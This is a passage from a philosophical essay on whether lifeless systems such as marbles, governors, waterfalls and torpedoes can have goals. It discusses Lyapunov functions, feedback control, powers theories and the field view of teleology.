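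Mathematicians call a quantity of this kind a Lyapunov function, after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who introduced the idea in 1892. It is lowest at the resting state and falls along the paths that lead there. It need not be an energy, but *Numerical methods that preserve a Lyapunov function for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) notes that people often call it the "energy" of a system, by analogy with physical systems that lose energy.

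Suppose that *x* is the number of foxes on an island above the usual number, *y* is the same for rabbits in suitable units, and time is in years. A simple model of their numbers is

dx/dt = −x + y
dy/dt = −x − y

Foxes multiply when there are extra rabbits, and rabbits decline when there are extra foxes. Each population also tends to return to its usual level by itself. The table shows how the two populations on the island change after a good spring for rabbits.

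| Years | Extra foxes (x) | Extra rabbits (y) | x² + y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The number of foxes at first moves away from its usual level, but x² + y² falls throughout. Its rate of change is 2x(−x + y) + 2y(−x − y). The terms in *xy* cancel, leaving −2(x² + y²), which is negative unless both populations are at their usual levels. The sum behaves just as an energy would, although it is not measured in joules.

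The populations do not take the most direct route either. On a graph of *x* against *y*, they spiral inwards, always moving at 45 degrees to the straight line towards the resting point. This is an instance of a general result. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* reports that, under mild assumptions, any system with a Lyapunov function can be written in a form where the slope of that function determines the motion, though the motion is not always straight downhill.

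The quantity x² + 2y² also falls, just as x² + y² does. Its rate of decrease is 2x² + 2xy + 4y², which is positive everywhere except at the resting point. Both quantities are lowest there, so either one identifies where the island will settle. But nothing in the model determines which of them the foxes and rabbits are "minimising".

### The converse Lyapunov theorem

Lyapunov showed that finding such a function is enough to prove that a resting state is stable. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, surveys answers to the converse question of whether every stable resting state has such a function.

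One answer, due to Vladimir Zubov, covers systems of the form dx/dt = f(x), where *x* now stands for the whole state of the system. The rule *f* must stay the same over time and must not change too abruptly from one state to the next, so that each starting state has only one future. The resting state must also be asymptotically stable. This means that a system that starts close enough to it will stay close and approach it as time goes on. Under the first two conditions, a resting state is asymptotically stable if and only if its basin of attraction has a continuous function that is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else in the basin and always falling along the paths to the resting state. (Zubov's version also specifies how quickly the function falls, and requires it to approach 1 at the edge of the basin.)

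José Luis Massera had already found a way to construct functions of this kind. For each starting state, one adds up how far the system will be from rest over the whole of its future:

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(|φ(τ, x)|) dτ

Here φ(τ, x) is the state of the system after time τ, and α is a function that gives small distances little enough weight to keep the total finite. *V* falls over time because there is less of the future left to add up. On the island, if α squares the distance, *V* is (x² + y²)/2.

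Massera's construction makes the theorem less surprising. It uses the path by which a system settles to define a quantity that falls along that path, so saying that the system minimises this quantity only restates that it settles.

The conditions exclude a frictionless pendulum, which never settles, and any system that always returns but makes a large excursion first, however small the nudge. But mathematicians have extended the theorem well beyond Zubov's equation. Kellett describes versions for systems that change in steps, for systems with more than one possible future and for attractors that are not single states. The last of these would cover the clock. *A categorical view on the converse Lyapunov theorem* (2023) argues that the equivalence holds for the same reason in all the settings it considers.

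We can therefore describe anything that settles stably as minimising something. The marble minimises its mechanical energy, and the blood system minimises the square of its deviation from 90 per cent water. So defining goal-directedness as minimising some quantity does not distinguish the two.

Requiring the quantity to be a physical energy would make the problem worse, because the marble would still qualify but the kidneys, which use up energy from food as they work, might not. *Constructive Proof of Global Lyapunov Function as Potential Function* (2010) argues that a Lyapunov function for a whole system is equivalent to what physicists call a potential function. Even if this is right, it does not distinguish marbles from kidneys, because both would have a potential function.

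Kodaj's definition never mentions energy, but anything that settles stably at its goal and meets the theorem's other conditions minimises some quantity anyway. The important question is therefore whether the definition requires anything else.

### Goals and the observer's interest

Perhaps plastic and persistent systems have goals only relative to people's interest in them. This would explain the difference between the kidneys and the marble, since we care whether our blood stays at 90 per cent water but few of us care where a marble comes to rest.

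Bedau objects that there would then have been no goal-directed systems without human beings. He also points out that people take no interest in most of the goals of living things. There are surely forms of life that nobody will ever discover, and they still have goals.

Someone who holds the view could answer both objections by saying that a system has a goal if it *would* interest an observer who came across it. Similarly, a ruby in a dark cave is red because it would look red in daylight. Others might accept that there were no goals before there were people. Okasha's suggestion that goal-directed processes may share nothing except the reaction they produce in observers points toward the second answer.

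Bedau's remaining objection, which is harder to answer, is that someone can care very much whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl, for instance because of a bet, without the marble acquiring a goal. One could reply that this is the wrong kind of interest, and that the observer has to see the marble as trying to get to the bottom. But then the account uses the notion of a goal to explain what the observer is doing, and the observer can still be mistaken about the marble.

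### More complicated pendulums

Nagel suspected that pendulums are too simple to have goals, so he required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent. That is, within limits, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. Bedau finds it unclear which variables Nagel meant, so he tries several versions of the condition.

The simplest version requires at least two independent variables of any kind. Bedau thinks this excludes an ordinary pendulum, but he describes two others that meet the requirement. One hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. The other hangs from a balloon that rises and falls with the air pressure, which changes the pull of gravity on the bob by about 0.03 per cent per kilometre. The temperature and the air pressure do not depend on gravity, so each pendulum has two independent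 variables, but neither seems to have a goal. Most real pendulums stretch, wear or are subject to changing air resistance, so the condition excludes little besides the idealised pendulums of textbooks.

Nagel's requirement that a system's variables be independent may not exclude even the pendulum. A swinging pendulum can pass through any position at a range of speeds, so its position and velocity are independent in Nagel's sense. The requirement excludes the pendulum only if velocity does not count as one of its variables.

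Perhaps the temperature and the air pressure should not count, because they do not help to bring the bob back. The next version therefore requires two independent *restoring* forces. The blood system has them, since the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also has them, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob towards its lowest point, but adding a magnet does not seem to give a pendulum a goal.

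One could add that the restoring forces must be coordinated, which gravity and magnetism are not. Bedau answers that the kidneys and muscles are not coordinated either. In his description, each responds directly only to the amount of water in the blood, much as gravity and magnetism each act on the bob without affecting each other. The condition therefore excludes a system that does seem to have a goal. (He adds that some complex equilibrium systems without goals would meet it anyway.)

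His description of the blood simplifies Nagel's, which was itself simplified. In real mammals, the brain detects changes in the concentration of the blood and adjusts both thirst and a hormone that controls how much water the kidneys retain, so the real system may be coordinated after all. But it is easy to imagine an animal with the simplified system, and it would apparently still regulate its blood for the sake of something. Coordination therefore does not seem to be necessary for a process to be goal-directed.

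Another version requires the deflecting forces to be independent of the restoring forces. This excludes all the pendulums, because how far a gust pushes the bob determines how hard gravity pulls it back. But it also excludes most systems that have goals. When an animal drinks more, its kidneys remove more water, and they would be useless otherwise. Persistence means that the correction depends on the disturbance, so the independence requirement contradicts one of the two conditions it was meant to supplement. Nagel later allowed the dependence as long as the system's own construction brings it about. This amendment suits devices such as the governor of a steam engine.

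The last version Bedau considers, taken from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal link between the deflecting and restoring forces not be simple and direct. The links in a guided missile or a woodpecker hunting for grubs are neither. But Bedau invents an absurd machine that also meets this condition. A steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and this pendulum hangs from the bob of another. The apparatus sits in a chamber without gravity. A waterfall outside powers the magnet, and the temperature of the rubber band depends on the number of vehicles crossing the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal link is now very indirect, but the machine still has no goal.

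Bedau infers that no amount of complexity would be enough, and concludes that what the marble lacks is a benefit to someone or something. The inference is a little hasty, because many small additions can together make a difference that no single one makes, as when grains of sand form a heap. The complexity of his machine is also unhelpful, because the traffic on the bridge does not depend on where the bob is. The machine shows that not just any complexity is enough, but a particular kind of organisation might be.

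### Barriers in the bowl

Kodaj instead keeps plasticity and persistence as his only two conditions and denies that the marble meets both. He is answering the philosopher Justin Garson, who objected in 2016 that such definitions are too broad. Garson's marble reaches the bottom of the bowl from any point on the edge, and Garson thought it persistent too, because "it can adjust its trajectory in the face of obstacles".

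Kodaj replies that the marble is "obviously not persistent". If someone fixes barriers to the inside of the bowl to make a kind of maze, the marble gets stuck on its way down, whereas a rat would find a way through.

He is right that many barriers would stop the marble. Without a push, a marble in a pocket one centimetre deep stays there, like water in a hollow, even if the bottom of the bowl is much lower. But "obviously" is too strong, because a marble that hits a thin peg bounces off or rolls round it and carries on down, and a fast one will cross a low ridge.

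Part of the disagreement is over whether persistence means recovering from a nudge or getting round a barrier. A nudge changes only the marble's state *x*, whereas a barrier changes the rule *f* that governs its motion. If the bottom of the bowl is an attractor, the marble will recover from any nudge that leaves it in the basin of attraction. That doesn't guarantee it will get round a barrier, which can create a new attractor behind it. Bedau calls the marble persistent because it recovers from nudges, while Kodaj says it is not persistent, since barriers trap it.

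If persistence also requires getting past a reasonable range of barriers, Kodaj's solution does better than any condition Bedau tests. A board placed in the way of the bob would stop even the pendulum connected to the Golden Gate Bridge. The blood system, by contrast, can survive a large change to its own parts. When someone donates a kidney, the remaining one takes over enough of the work to keep the blood's water content steady.

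### The pull of the Sun

Appealing to barriers does not rule out a process that nothing can block. Kodaj considers the Sun's gravitational pull on the Earth, supposing for the sake of argument that it manifests a disposition. The Sun attracts the Earth wherever the Earth is, which looks like plasticity, and no obstacle prevents it from doing so, which looks like persistence. His definition would then imply that the Sun has the goal of attracting the Earth.

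Kodaj answers that the Sun is persistent only vacuously. Nothing can shield the Earth from gravity, so the claim that the Sun overcomes every obstacle is true only in the way "all unicorns love jazz" is. He therefore requires a goal-directed thing to be non-vacuously persistent, meaning that obstacles to its progress must be possible.

This excludes the Sun, but it might also exclude things that do have goals. A ghost looking for its grave surely has a goal, even if nothing could obstruct it and it never has to correct its course. Kodaj cannot dismiss the ghost as physically impossible, since he used the equally impossible Moon Stone against Hawthorne and Nolan.

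He could have given a better answer, that the pull is not plastic. The Sun pulls on the Earth with a force of about 3.5 × 10²² newtons at its present distance, and at twice that distance the force would be a quarter as strong. Different starting points therefore lead to different forces, which look alike only if we describe them all as "attracting the Earth". Kodaj's own reply to Woodfield rules out describing the distances precisely and the pull only vaguely in this way. If the supposed goal is instead for the Earth to reach the Sun, the Earth's orbit shows that the pull does not reliably bring this about.

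Kodaj adds that his definition gives the right result for forces that can be blocked, because electric forces do not get round nonconducting materials placed between charged bodies. The physics is wrong, since electric fields pass through nonconductors, though often weakened. A charged comb will attract scraps of paper through a sheet of plastic. A conductor, such as an earthed metal box around one of the charges, does block an electric field. His point holds with this correction, because the force does not get round the metal.

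### Perfume in a maze

A gas is a harder case for Kodaj than the marble or the Sun. Suppose some perfume is released in one corner of a closed maze. Its molecules wander at random, and after some hours the perfume has spread evenly through all the passages. It would reach the same state from any other corner, so it is plastic. If someone closes a door, the perfume gets round it by another route, even one that at first leads the wrong way. It does not collect in dead ends as marbles do. Its persistence is not vacuous either, because completely sealing off a passage would keep the perfume out. The perfume even minimises its free energy (roughly, the energy available to do work) as it spreads. Yet it does not seem to have the goal of filling the maze.

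Kodaj could answer that perfume does not correct its course. Each molecule wanders just as it did before the door closed, and some molecules were already taking the other route. A rat, by contrast, changes what it does because the door is closed. This difference seems real, but tests of plasticity and persistence cannot detect it because they compare only starting points, obstacles and end states. To rely on this difference, Kodaj would have to explain what makes a change in behaviour a correction, and that depends on how the thing responds to the obstacle as well as on where it ends up.

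## A steam-engine governor: feedback and set points

A steam engine with a governor changes what it does when something disturbs it, and one can point to the parts responsible. By contrast, when a door closes in a maze full of perfume, no molecule changes what it does because of the door. Falling water has no parts like the governor's, so feedback may be what separates it from things with goals.

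*Historical Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on control theory, explains that James Watt adapted the governor from windmills in the late 1780s. A mill's engine slows down when workers connect more machines to it and speeds up when they disconnect some. The governor counters these changes with two heavy balls that hang on arms from a spindle, which turns with the engine. If the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and the arms move a lever that partly closes the steam valve. Less steam reaches the engine, so it slows down. If the engine runs too slowly, the balls drop inwards, the valve opens wider and the engine speeds up. Engineers call this loop negative feedback because its effect opposes the change that started it. The governor's set point is the speed it is arranged to hold.

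### A load that costs ten revolutions a minute

Suppose an engine runs at its set point of 100 revolutions per minute (rpm), and a new load would slow it to 90 rpm without a governor. Its proportional governor lets in extra steam in proportion to the error, the gap between the set point and the actual speed. The governor's gain is 4, so for each rpm of error it lets in enough extra steam to raise the speed of an ungoverned engine by 4 rpm. If the error settles at *e*, the governor makes up 4*e* of the 10 rpm, so *e* = 10 − 4*e*. The error is therefore 2 rpm, and the engine runs at 98 rpm.

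The governor can't remove the last 2 rpm of error, because at exactly 100 rpm it would let in no extra steam and the load would slow the engine again. Early flyball governors had this fault, as Kang (2016) notes in *Origin of Stability Analysis*. A gain of 9 would reduce the error to 1 rpm, but a governor that corrects too strongly can make the engine "hunt", swinging above and below 100 rpm. A better cure is to add steam in proportion to the error accumulated over time, so that the supply keeps growing until the error is zero.

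The lecture slides in Lund University's *Feedback* (2019) give a model of the engine. Measured from its normal running speed, it is

J dx/dt = −Dx + K(r − x) − L

where *x* is how far the speed is above 100 rpm, *J* measures how hard it is to change the engine's speed, *D* is friction, *L* is the extra load and *r* is how far someone has raised the set point. *K* is the strength of the governor's response, and the gain is *K* divided by *D*. When the speed has settled, *x* is (Kr − L)/(D + K). With a gain of 4, raising the set point by 10 rpm raises the speed by 8. Raising it by 2.5 rpm would bring the loaded engine back to exactly 100.

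In this example the set point and the attractor are different. The set point is still 100 rpm under load, but the engine settles at 98 rpm and returns there if someone briefly speeds it up. A marble in a bowl has a resting place but no set point that could differ from it.

However, the equation does not show whether the engine has a governor. The terms −Dx and −Kx combine into −(D + K)x, so an ungoverned engine with five times the friction, and enough steam to run at 100 rpm, would respond to the load in the same way, settling at 98 rpm just as quickly. Its steam supply would stay constant, and the load would slow it only a little because friction falls as the engine slows. Someone who recorded only loads and speeds could not tell the two engines apart. They could do so by holding the governor's arms in place, because the governed engine would then slow to 90 rpm.

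### How a governor differs from a marble

In a loose sense, even a marble in a bowl has negative feedback, because the slope pushes it back harder the further it rolls up the side. SERC's *Equilibrium, Stability, Behavior Over Time, Linear Process, and Time Delays* (2006), a teaching page, links negative feedback to stable equilibrium and illustrates equilibrium with a ball in a bowl. If feedback meant only this kind of restoring push, it would not solve the equilibrium problem.

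Unlike the marble, which has only the slope under it, the governor has a part that responds to the error. In Watt's design, the arms both register the speed and move the valve. Later engineers used separate devices for these two functions, a sensor and an actuator, with a controller between them to determine the response.

The governor also uses a separate supply of energy. A finger that pushes a five-gram marble one centimetre up the side of a bowl gives it about half a thousandth of a joule, and this energy carries the marble back down. A load on the engine takes energy away. The boiler supplies the energy that restores the speed, and the governor's arms only control how much of it reaches the engine.

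Feedback with a separate energy supply can hold an object in a position that the other forces on it would push it away from. *Historical Introduction* gives the example of standing people, who would fall over without small, unconscious muscle movements. Neither a standing person nor an aircraft in level flight is at a minimum of potential energy, so defining goals in terms of potential energy would exclude some of the best examples of feedback.

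Finally, someone can change the governor's set point without changing the load, the friction or the boiler pressure, for instance by altering the length of the rod between the arms and the valve. The engine then settles at a new speed because the governor lets in a different amount of steam.

Water can be part of a system that has all three features. When someone flushes a toilet, a float in the cistern sinks with the water and opens a valve. Water under pressure flows in until the float rises and closes the valve, and bending the float's arm changes the level at which this happens. The Greek engineer Ktesibios seems to have used a similar float in a water clock in the third century BC. The lake behind the dam above the waterfall also returns to a fixed level after someone pumps water out of it, but the river brings five cubic metres a second however far the lake is from full. The waterfall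 likewise has no part that responds to how far the water is from the pool.

### The cybernetic account

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) used feedback to define teleology. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay was central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Wiener later coined the name from the Greek word for governance, as a tribute to Maxwell's 1868 paper on the stability of governors.

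Rosenblueth and colleagues first distinguish active from passive behaviour. A thing behaves actively if it is the source of the energy it puts out, and passively if that energy comes straight from an outside push, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the thing reaches some definite relation to another object or event. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague. A clock is not purposeful in this sense, although people make clocks for a purpose, because its hands have no final position to move towards.

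Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that negative feedback controls as it happens. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for the snake to correct by watching the frog. Lifting a glass of water to drink is teleological, because the person corrects the movement all the way. Damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, can make the hand swing more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth. They compare this to a machine that overshoots with every correction, and suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control such feedback.

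This account excludes the waterfall because no signal about the pool affects the water on its way down. The account's distinction between active and passive behaviour does not exclude it. Water at the lip has stored energy because of its height, and nothing needs to push it down, so its fall might well count as active.

Rosenblueth and colleagues say they study what goes into a thing and what comes out, not its internal structure. That seems hard to reconcile with a definition based on feedback, because the governed engine and the engine with five times the friction respond to every load in the same way, though only one has a governor. An observer could tell them apart by also recording the steam, but would have to know that the steam mattered.

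Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, restates the idea of feedback more broadly. An object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act indirectly on it to oppose that behaviour. Only the word "indirectly" excludes the marble, since the slope opposes the marble directly. An account of goals would therefore have to explain what makes an effect indirect. The example of the governor suggests that an effect is indirect when it passes through a part that controls another source of energy.

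### Goals that do not exist

According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, a thing needs "signals from the goal" at some time to reach that goal. But a goal that doesn't exist can't send signals. Tugby, who traces this objection to another of Taylor's papers from 1950, gives the example of scientists looking for a chemical element that doesn't exist. Their search has a goal, but they can't be responding to signals from the element.

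The governor raises the same difficulty in a milder form. While the engine runs at 98 rpm, the target speed of 100 rpm does not exist and so cannot send a signal. The arms respond to the actual speed. Elsewhere in the essay, Rosenblueth and colleagues describe feedback as control by the error, the difference between the present state and the final state interpreted as the purpose. This description suits the governor much better, because one of the two states being compared can be a setting inside the machine.

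Tugby discusses a 1979 proposal by Adams that an internal representation fixes the goal of a feedback system, as the position of the dial might fix the goal of a thermostat. Suppose the dial is at 25 degrees in a house so cold that the heater, running all the time, can only keep it at 18. The thermostat would behave the same way if the dial were at 30, so the dial, rather than what happens in the house, determines which temperature is the goal. A definition based on set points can therefore allow for goals that a thing never reaches, or even could not reach.

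Tugby objects that representing something that does not exist seems to require a mind, which a thermostat lacks. If "represents" is only a metaphor here, it can't explain what makes the goal real. One could reply that the dial only has to determine the temperature at which the thermostat would switch the heater off, and an ordinary physical part can do that without representing anything.

This reply works for temperatures and speeds, which lie on scales that the devices already measure, so feedback can explain how a device seeks a temperature that its surroundings never reach. The reply is less convincing for the missing element. The scientists can compare each sample with a description that no sample meets, but a description is much closer to a thought than a dial position is, so feedback alone apparently cannot explain how anyone looks for something that does not exist.

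### Disconnecting the governor

Ernest Nagel used the governor to defend his revised condition, that a system's own structure, and not the laws of nature alone, must make its restoring forces match the disturbing ones. In a passage that Bedau quotes, Nagel points out that if the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because no known law of nature connects them. They are connected only because someone has linked the parts. Nagel adds that if this connection were a law of nature, one could no longer describe the system as directed at a certain speed. He hoped his condition would exclude the pendulum, since gravity pulls back a displaced bob without anyone having to link the two.

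Bedau replies that one can do the same to the marble by shattering the bowl or slicing off its sides. If someone then nudges the marble, it rolls away and does not come back. The laws of nature guarantee the marble's return only in combination with the shape of the bowl, just as they guarantee the engine's steady speed only in combination with the governor. The marble therefore meets Nagel's condition.

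Bedau's reply seems right. Lifting the marble out of the bowl and putting it on the table would end its tendency to return without breaking anything. This answers the objection that shattering the bowl destroys it, whereas a disconnected governor is still a governor. The reply also applies to the waterfall, since the water would no longer run to the pool if someone levelled the ground.

This reply does not undermine the argument from the changeable set point, because that argument concerns what happens while every part is intact and connected. Bedau could answer that the marble's resting place is changeable too, since sliding the bowl ten centimetres along the table moves the resting place by the same distance. But the bowl pushes the marble, so moving the bowl changes the force on the marble directly. Lengthening the rod changes the force on the engine only through the valve, so if the valve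 is jammed, the engine runs exactly as before.

A changeable setting is not enough to make a process goal-directed. Suppose a motor slides the marble's bowl to whatever position someone selects on a dial. Turning the dial does not push the marble directly, and the motor has its own energy supply, yet the marble seems no more goal-directed than it would in a fixed bowl. The motor does not respond to where the marble is. If a camera tracked the marble, and the motor tilted the bowl until the marble reached the selected place, the apparatus would have everything the governor has, and it would be much less obvious that it had no goal.

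Bedau says in a note that conclusions like his about plasticity and persistence also apply to definitions based on feedback, but the shattered bowl example doesn't establish this. He would have to argue that even the bowl with the camera lacks a goal, and he could base that argument on his view that goals require a benefit to someone or something.

### Whose goal is it?

Even if a steady speed is a goal, it may belong to the people who built or use the engine. *Historical Introduction* takes roughly this view, saying that science has stopped attributing purpose to objects themselves, while engineers design systems to do tasks chosen beforehand. Rosenblueth and colleagues disagree, because they think some machines with feedback are "intrinsically purposeful", unlike a gun, which has only its user's purpose since one can also fire it at random.

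In a later paper reported by Tugby, Rosenblueth and Wiener give a good argument that a designer's intentions do not determine a machine's goal. The goal can differ from the intended one, as when a complicated weapon turns out to pursue targets that nobody meant it to attack. Similarly, suppose the rod slips and the governor now holds the engine at 120 rpm, closing the valve at 125 and opening it at 115. Nobody wants this speed, so no person's wishes can explain why the engine keeps returning to it.

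But the same example suggests that the standard for calling the governor faulty comes from the mill's owner, who wants it to hold the engine at 100 rpm. Nothing in the slipped rod makes 120 rpm a mistake. If the owner later bought looms that needed 120 rpm, the governor would stop being faulty without any change in the engine.

A simple proportional governor may not have a definite set point of its own. Suppose the engine normally has only its own friction to overcome. One can describe the governor as set to 100 rpm and adjusting a fixed supply of steam, or equally well as set to 125 rpm with no fixed supply. Under the second description, the engine normally runs with a constant error of 25 rpm, which at a gain of 4 lets in just enough steam to hold 100 rpm. Both descriptions fit the same rod and valve and predict 98 rpm under the new load. People call 100 rpm the set point because it is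 the speed they want.

This ambiguity disappears if the governor responds to accumulated error, because the engine can then settle only where the error is zero. Such a machine has a definite target, even if its parts came together by accident. Whether missing the target is bad is a separate question. Some philosophers argue that an organism sets its own standard by keeping itself alive. But an engine may run equally well at 100 or 120 rpm, and only its users have a reason to prefer one speed.

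## Electrons, torpedoes and migrating cells: views that accept goals in lifeless things

The waterfall counts against a definition of goals only if a waterfall has no goal, and some philosophers and biologists would not readily grant that. Some think that anything with a causal power is directed at that power's effect. Others think that a thing, living or not, has a goal when something larger around it guides it. People hold both views for reasons unrelated to waterfalls, so neither is just an excuse for accepting an awkward result.

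### What a power is

Salt tends to dissolve in water, and poison tends to kill. Philosophers disagree about where such tendencies come from. As Tugby explains, categoricalists think a thing's properties determine only how it is, and separate laws of nature determine what it does. Under different laws, a stone with the same mass could behave differently. Powers theorists think the tendency belongs to the property itself, and they call such a property a power. On their view, nothing could have a stone's mass without tending to attract other bodies and resist a push.

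Specifying a power requires saying what it is a power to do. Solubility, for example, is the power to dissolve, and a grain of salt has it even if it never gets wet. Powers theorists therefore say that a power is directed at its effect.

Kroll (2017), in *Teleological Dispositions*, argues that this directedness can't be explained by what would happen in the right conditions, as when someone says that salt is soluble because it would dissolve if put in water. A poison is disposed to kill whoever swallows it, even someone who takes an antidote and survives. An object can also be such that it would shatter if struck without being disposed to shatter. Kroll imagines a concrete block that shatters only if a sledgehammer hits one particular spot with exactly the right force, which is nearly impossible. By coincidence, any blow in the next two seconds would land in just that way. For those two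 seconds the block would shatter if someone struck it, but it is no more disposed to shatter than before, because nothing in the block has changed.

Kroll therefore treats directedness as basic. When circumstances activate a disposition, either the effect follows at once or a process directed at the effect begins. Such a process would reach its end if nothing interrupted it. The swallowed poison starts to damage the organs, and without the antidote the damage would end in death. The process is directed at death even though it fails.

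Tugby uses this account to explain goals that a thing never reaches. A heat-seeking missile has the power to destroy a target even in storage, when it is not pursuing anything. If a decoy diverts it after launch, destroying the target remains its goal, because that is what its power is directed at.

### Electrons and thermostats

In a passage Kodaj quotes, the philosopher Robert Koons writes that causal powers are "inherently teleological". If a thing has the power to produce some effect, Koons counts producing it as one of the thing's natural functions. Following George Molnar, he also holds that a power is in a real sense "about" its effect, as a thought is about its object. Tugby doubts this comparison, borrowing Anna Marmodoro's point that someone can have a belief about a thing without striving for it, whereas an activated power tends to bring about its effect.

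Kodaj's counterexample to Koons is the electron, which has the power to repel other electrons. He says that it neither strives to repel them nor produces an electric field for the sake of repelling them, and that there are no better or worse ways for it to repel them. The last point seems the strongest, because it doesn't rely on intuitions about what electrons are like. A rat can take a good or a poor route to its food. Two electrons repel each other with a force of about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ newtons at one nanometre and a quarter of that at two, but they don't repel each other any less well at the greater distance.

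Tugby can accept most of this. He calls all powers end-directed, but he reserves "goal-directed" for the plastic and persistent powers of complex systems. An electron's charge is only end-directed. A thermostat's power to keep a room at 20 degrees is also goal-directed, because the thermostat can bring the room to that temperature from various starting temperatures and compensate for an open window. A marble's roundness is directed at rolling, but Tugby denies that rolling is its goal, because a marble pushed off course does not correct its path.

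Tugby and Kodaj agree that the electron has no goal, but they disagree about whether its directedness is a simpler form of what the thermostat has. Tugby thinks it is, and concludes that nature may be teleological at every level. Kodaj thinks that calling an electron's repulsion teleological only stretches the word's meaning. He says the same of a stricter proposal by Michele Paolini Paoletti, which, roughly, counts a power as teleological if it depends on nothing else about its owner and all the owner's other powers depend on it. An electron's charge plausibly meets the first condition, but Kodaj cannot see how meeting the second would turn repulsion into the pursuit of a goal.

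Kodaj is probably right about how people use "goal". But by his own definition, a thing with a goal has a *disposition* to reach some state. If Kroll is right, every disposition is already directed at an end, so plasticity and persistence would only determine which directed things have goals, not make them directed.

### A waterfall in the water cycle

On the powers view, falling water is directed at something, because its weight is a power to move towards the Earth. But this directedness does not entail having a goal, so a powers theorist can still agree with Kodaj's reviewer that a waterfall has no goal.

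It is harder to say whether the water is directed at the pool. If nothing interrupted it, the water would reach the pool, but it would also run on to the sea and later evaporate. Kroll's account implies that one of these stages could be the goal of the process and the others mere consequences, but it gives no way to tell which. The poison raises the same question, because the body decays after death. Tugby reports a complaint from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that directedness, Kroll's basic notion, is no better understood than disposition. This leaves the dispute about the water unresolved, though it hardly matters for poison, whose effects are well known.

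Tugby says that the water and rock cycles "might well be" goal-directed systems. One candidate for the water cycle's goal is a steady amount of water in the air. The atmosphere holds roughly 13,000 cubic kilometres of water, and about 500,000 cubic kilometres fall as rain and snow each year, so water stays in the air for nine or ten days on average. Most of any extra vapour would rain out within weeks, and if the air became drier, evaporation would replace the missing water. This resembles how a mammal's body keeps the amount of water in its blood steady, but it also resembles how a marble settles in a bowl, so the example is open to the equilibrium problem.

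A river that runs over a cliff helps return water to the sea, from which it evaporates again. If this water cycle has a goal, the waterfall may have a function without having a goal, like a coat peg.

Material from the Thomistic Institute, which teaches the thought of Thomas Aquinas, ranks such cases on a scale of at least five levels. The lowest level is a cause simply being directed towards its typical effect, as the phosphorus in a match head is directed towards flame. Complex lifeless processes such as the water and rock cycles are one level up. Water falling off a cliff would presumably belong at the lowest level, with the match.

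### Small things inside large fields

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock, who developed the field view at Duke University, look for direction outside the thing that has the goal. Their standard example is a homing torpedo. The target ship's engines fill the surrounding sea with sound, which is louder closer to the ship. The sound can guide the torpedo towards the ship from any starting point within this region, which gives the torpedo plasticity. If it snags on kelp or a current carries it away, it is usually still within the sound and can turn back, which gives it persistence. Feedback controls how it turns, as in the steam engine. McShea argues that this removes the mystery of goals that seem to act from the future, since the torpedo keeps coming back because the sound extends over a large space, not because a later event affects an earlier one.

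Cells that migrate through a developing embryo work in a similar way. Each cell moves within a chemical gradient, or a pattern of gene activity, much larger than itself. A cell that strays remains inside the gradient, which guides it back.

In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, Babcock and McShea (2023) state the theory in general terms. A field is a physical structure that extends over a region and influences smaller things anywhere within it. Their examples include the gravity around a large body, food diffusing through a pond and an advertising campaign. Fields provide "upper direction", whereas things of about the same size, such as two colliding bacteria, affect each other "laterally". Unlike Kodaj, Babcock and McShea treat plasticity and persistence only as signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition.

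A field can guide something without determining any of its individual movements. Many bacteria swim in a straight line, tumble into a random new direction and swim again. The food around them affects only how long they swim before tumbling. In a simplified case, a bacterium can move only towards the food or away from it. It swims at 20 micrometres a second, for one and a half seconds when heading towards the food and one second when heading away. An average pair of runs takes it 30 micrometres towards the food and 20 away, a gain of 10 micrometres in two and a half seconds. On average, it gets a millimetre closer to the food in about four minutes, although the direction of each run is random.

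Babcock and McShea conclude that direction always comes from outside. Without the gradient, the bacterium could not detect which way the food is. This conclusion is only partly right. The gradient explains why the bacterium went left rather than right, but a grain of sand in the same gradient does not go towards the food, because it lacks the bacterium's equipment. Babcock and McShea accept that this equipment is crucial, but they add in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* that describing a system's mechanisms is not enough to make sense of its having a goal. Kodaj would still object that, on this view, directedness does not belong to the nature of the thing itself.

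### A ball in a funnel

Babcock and McShea's closest example to the waterfall is a ball rolling down a funnel. The ball reaches the bottom wherever it starts, even if it is knocked sideways on the way, and they accept that it is "to some degree teleological". They admit that this sounds odd but think it captures a sense that the ball is at least slightly goal-directed.

Their theory also requires freedom, so it does not attribute goals to everything that moves. By freedom they mean movement that is independent of the field, which they argue is compatible with every movement having a cause. Imperfections in the funnel knock the ball off its path, so it has something to recover from. In a tube only slightly wider than the ball, the ball can hardly deviate, and they say it is no longer teleological. McShea also denies that a helium atom in a balloon has a goal, although the atom goes wherever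 someone moves the balloon. A driverless car could also lack goals if it had no sensors and only followed stored instructions for getting from a thousand starting points to a thousand destinations. It would not arrive if it started anywhere else, and it would stay off course if a pothole jolted it to one side.

The river above a waterfall is a lot like the funnel. Gravity is the field, and the sides of the valley bring water from all over the drainage basin into one channel. Water that a boulder deflects soon returns to its course. By analogy, this water is teleological to some degree.

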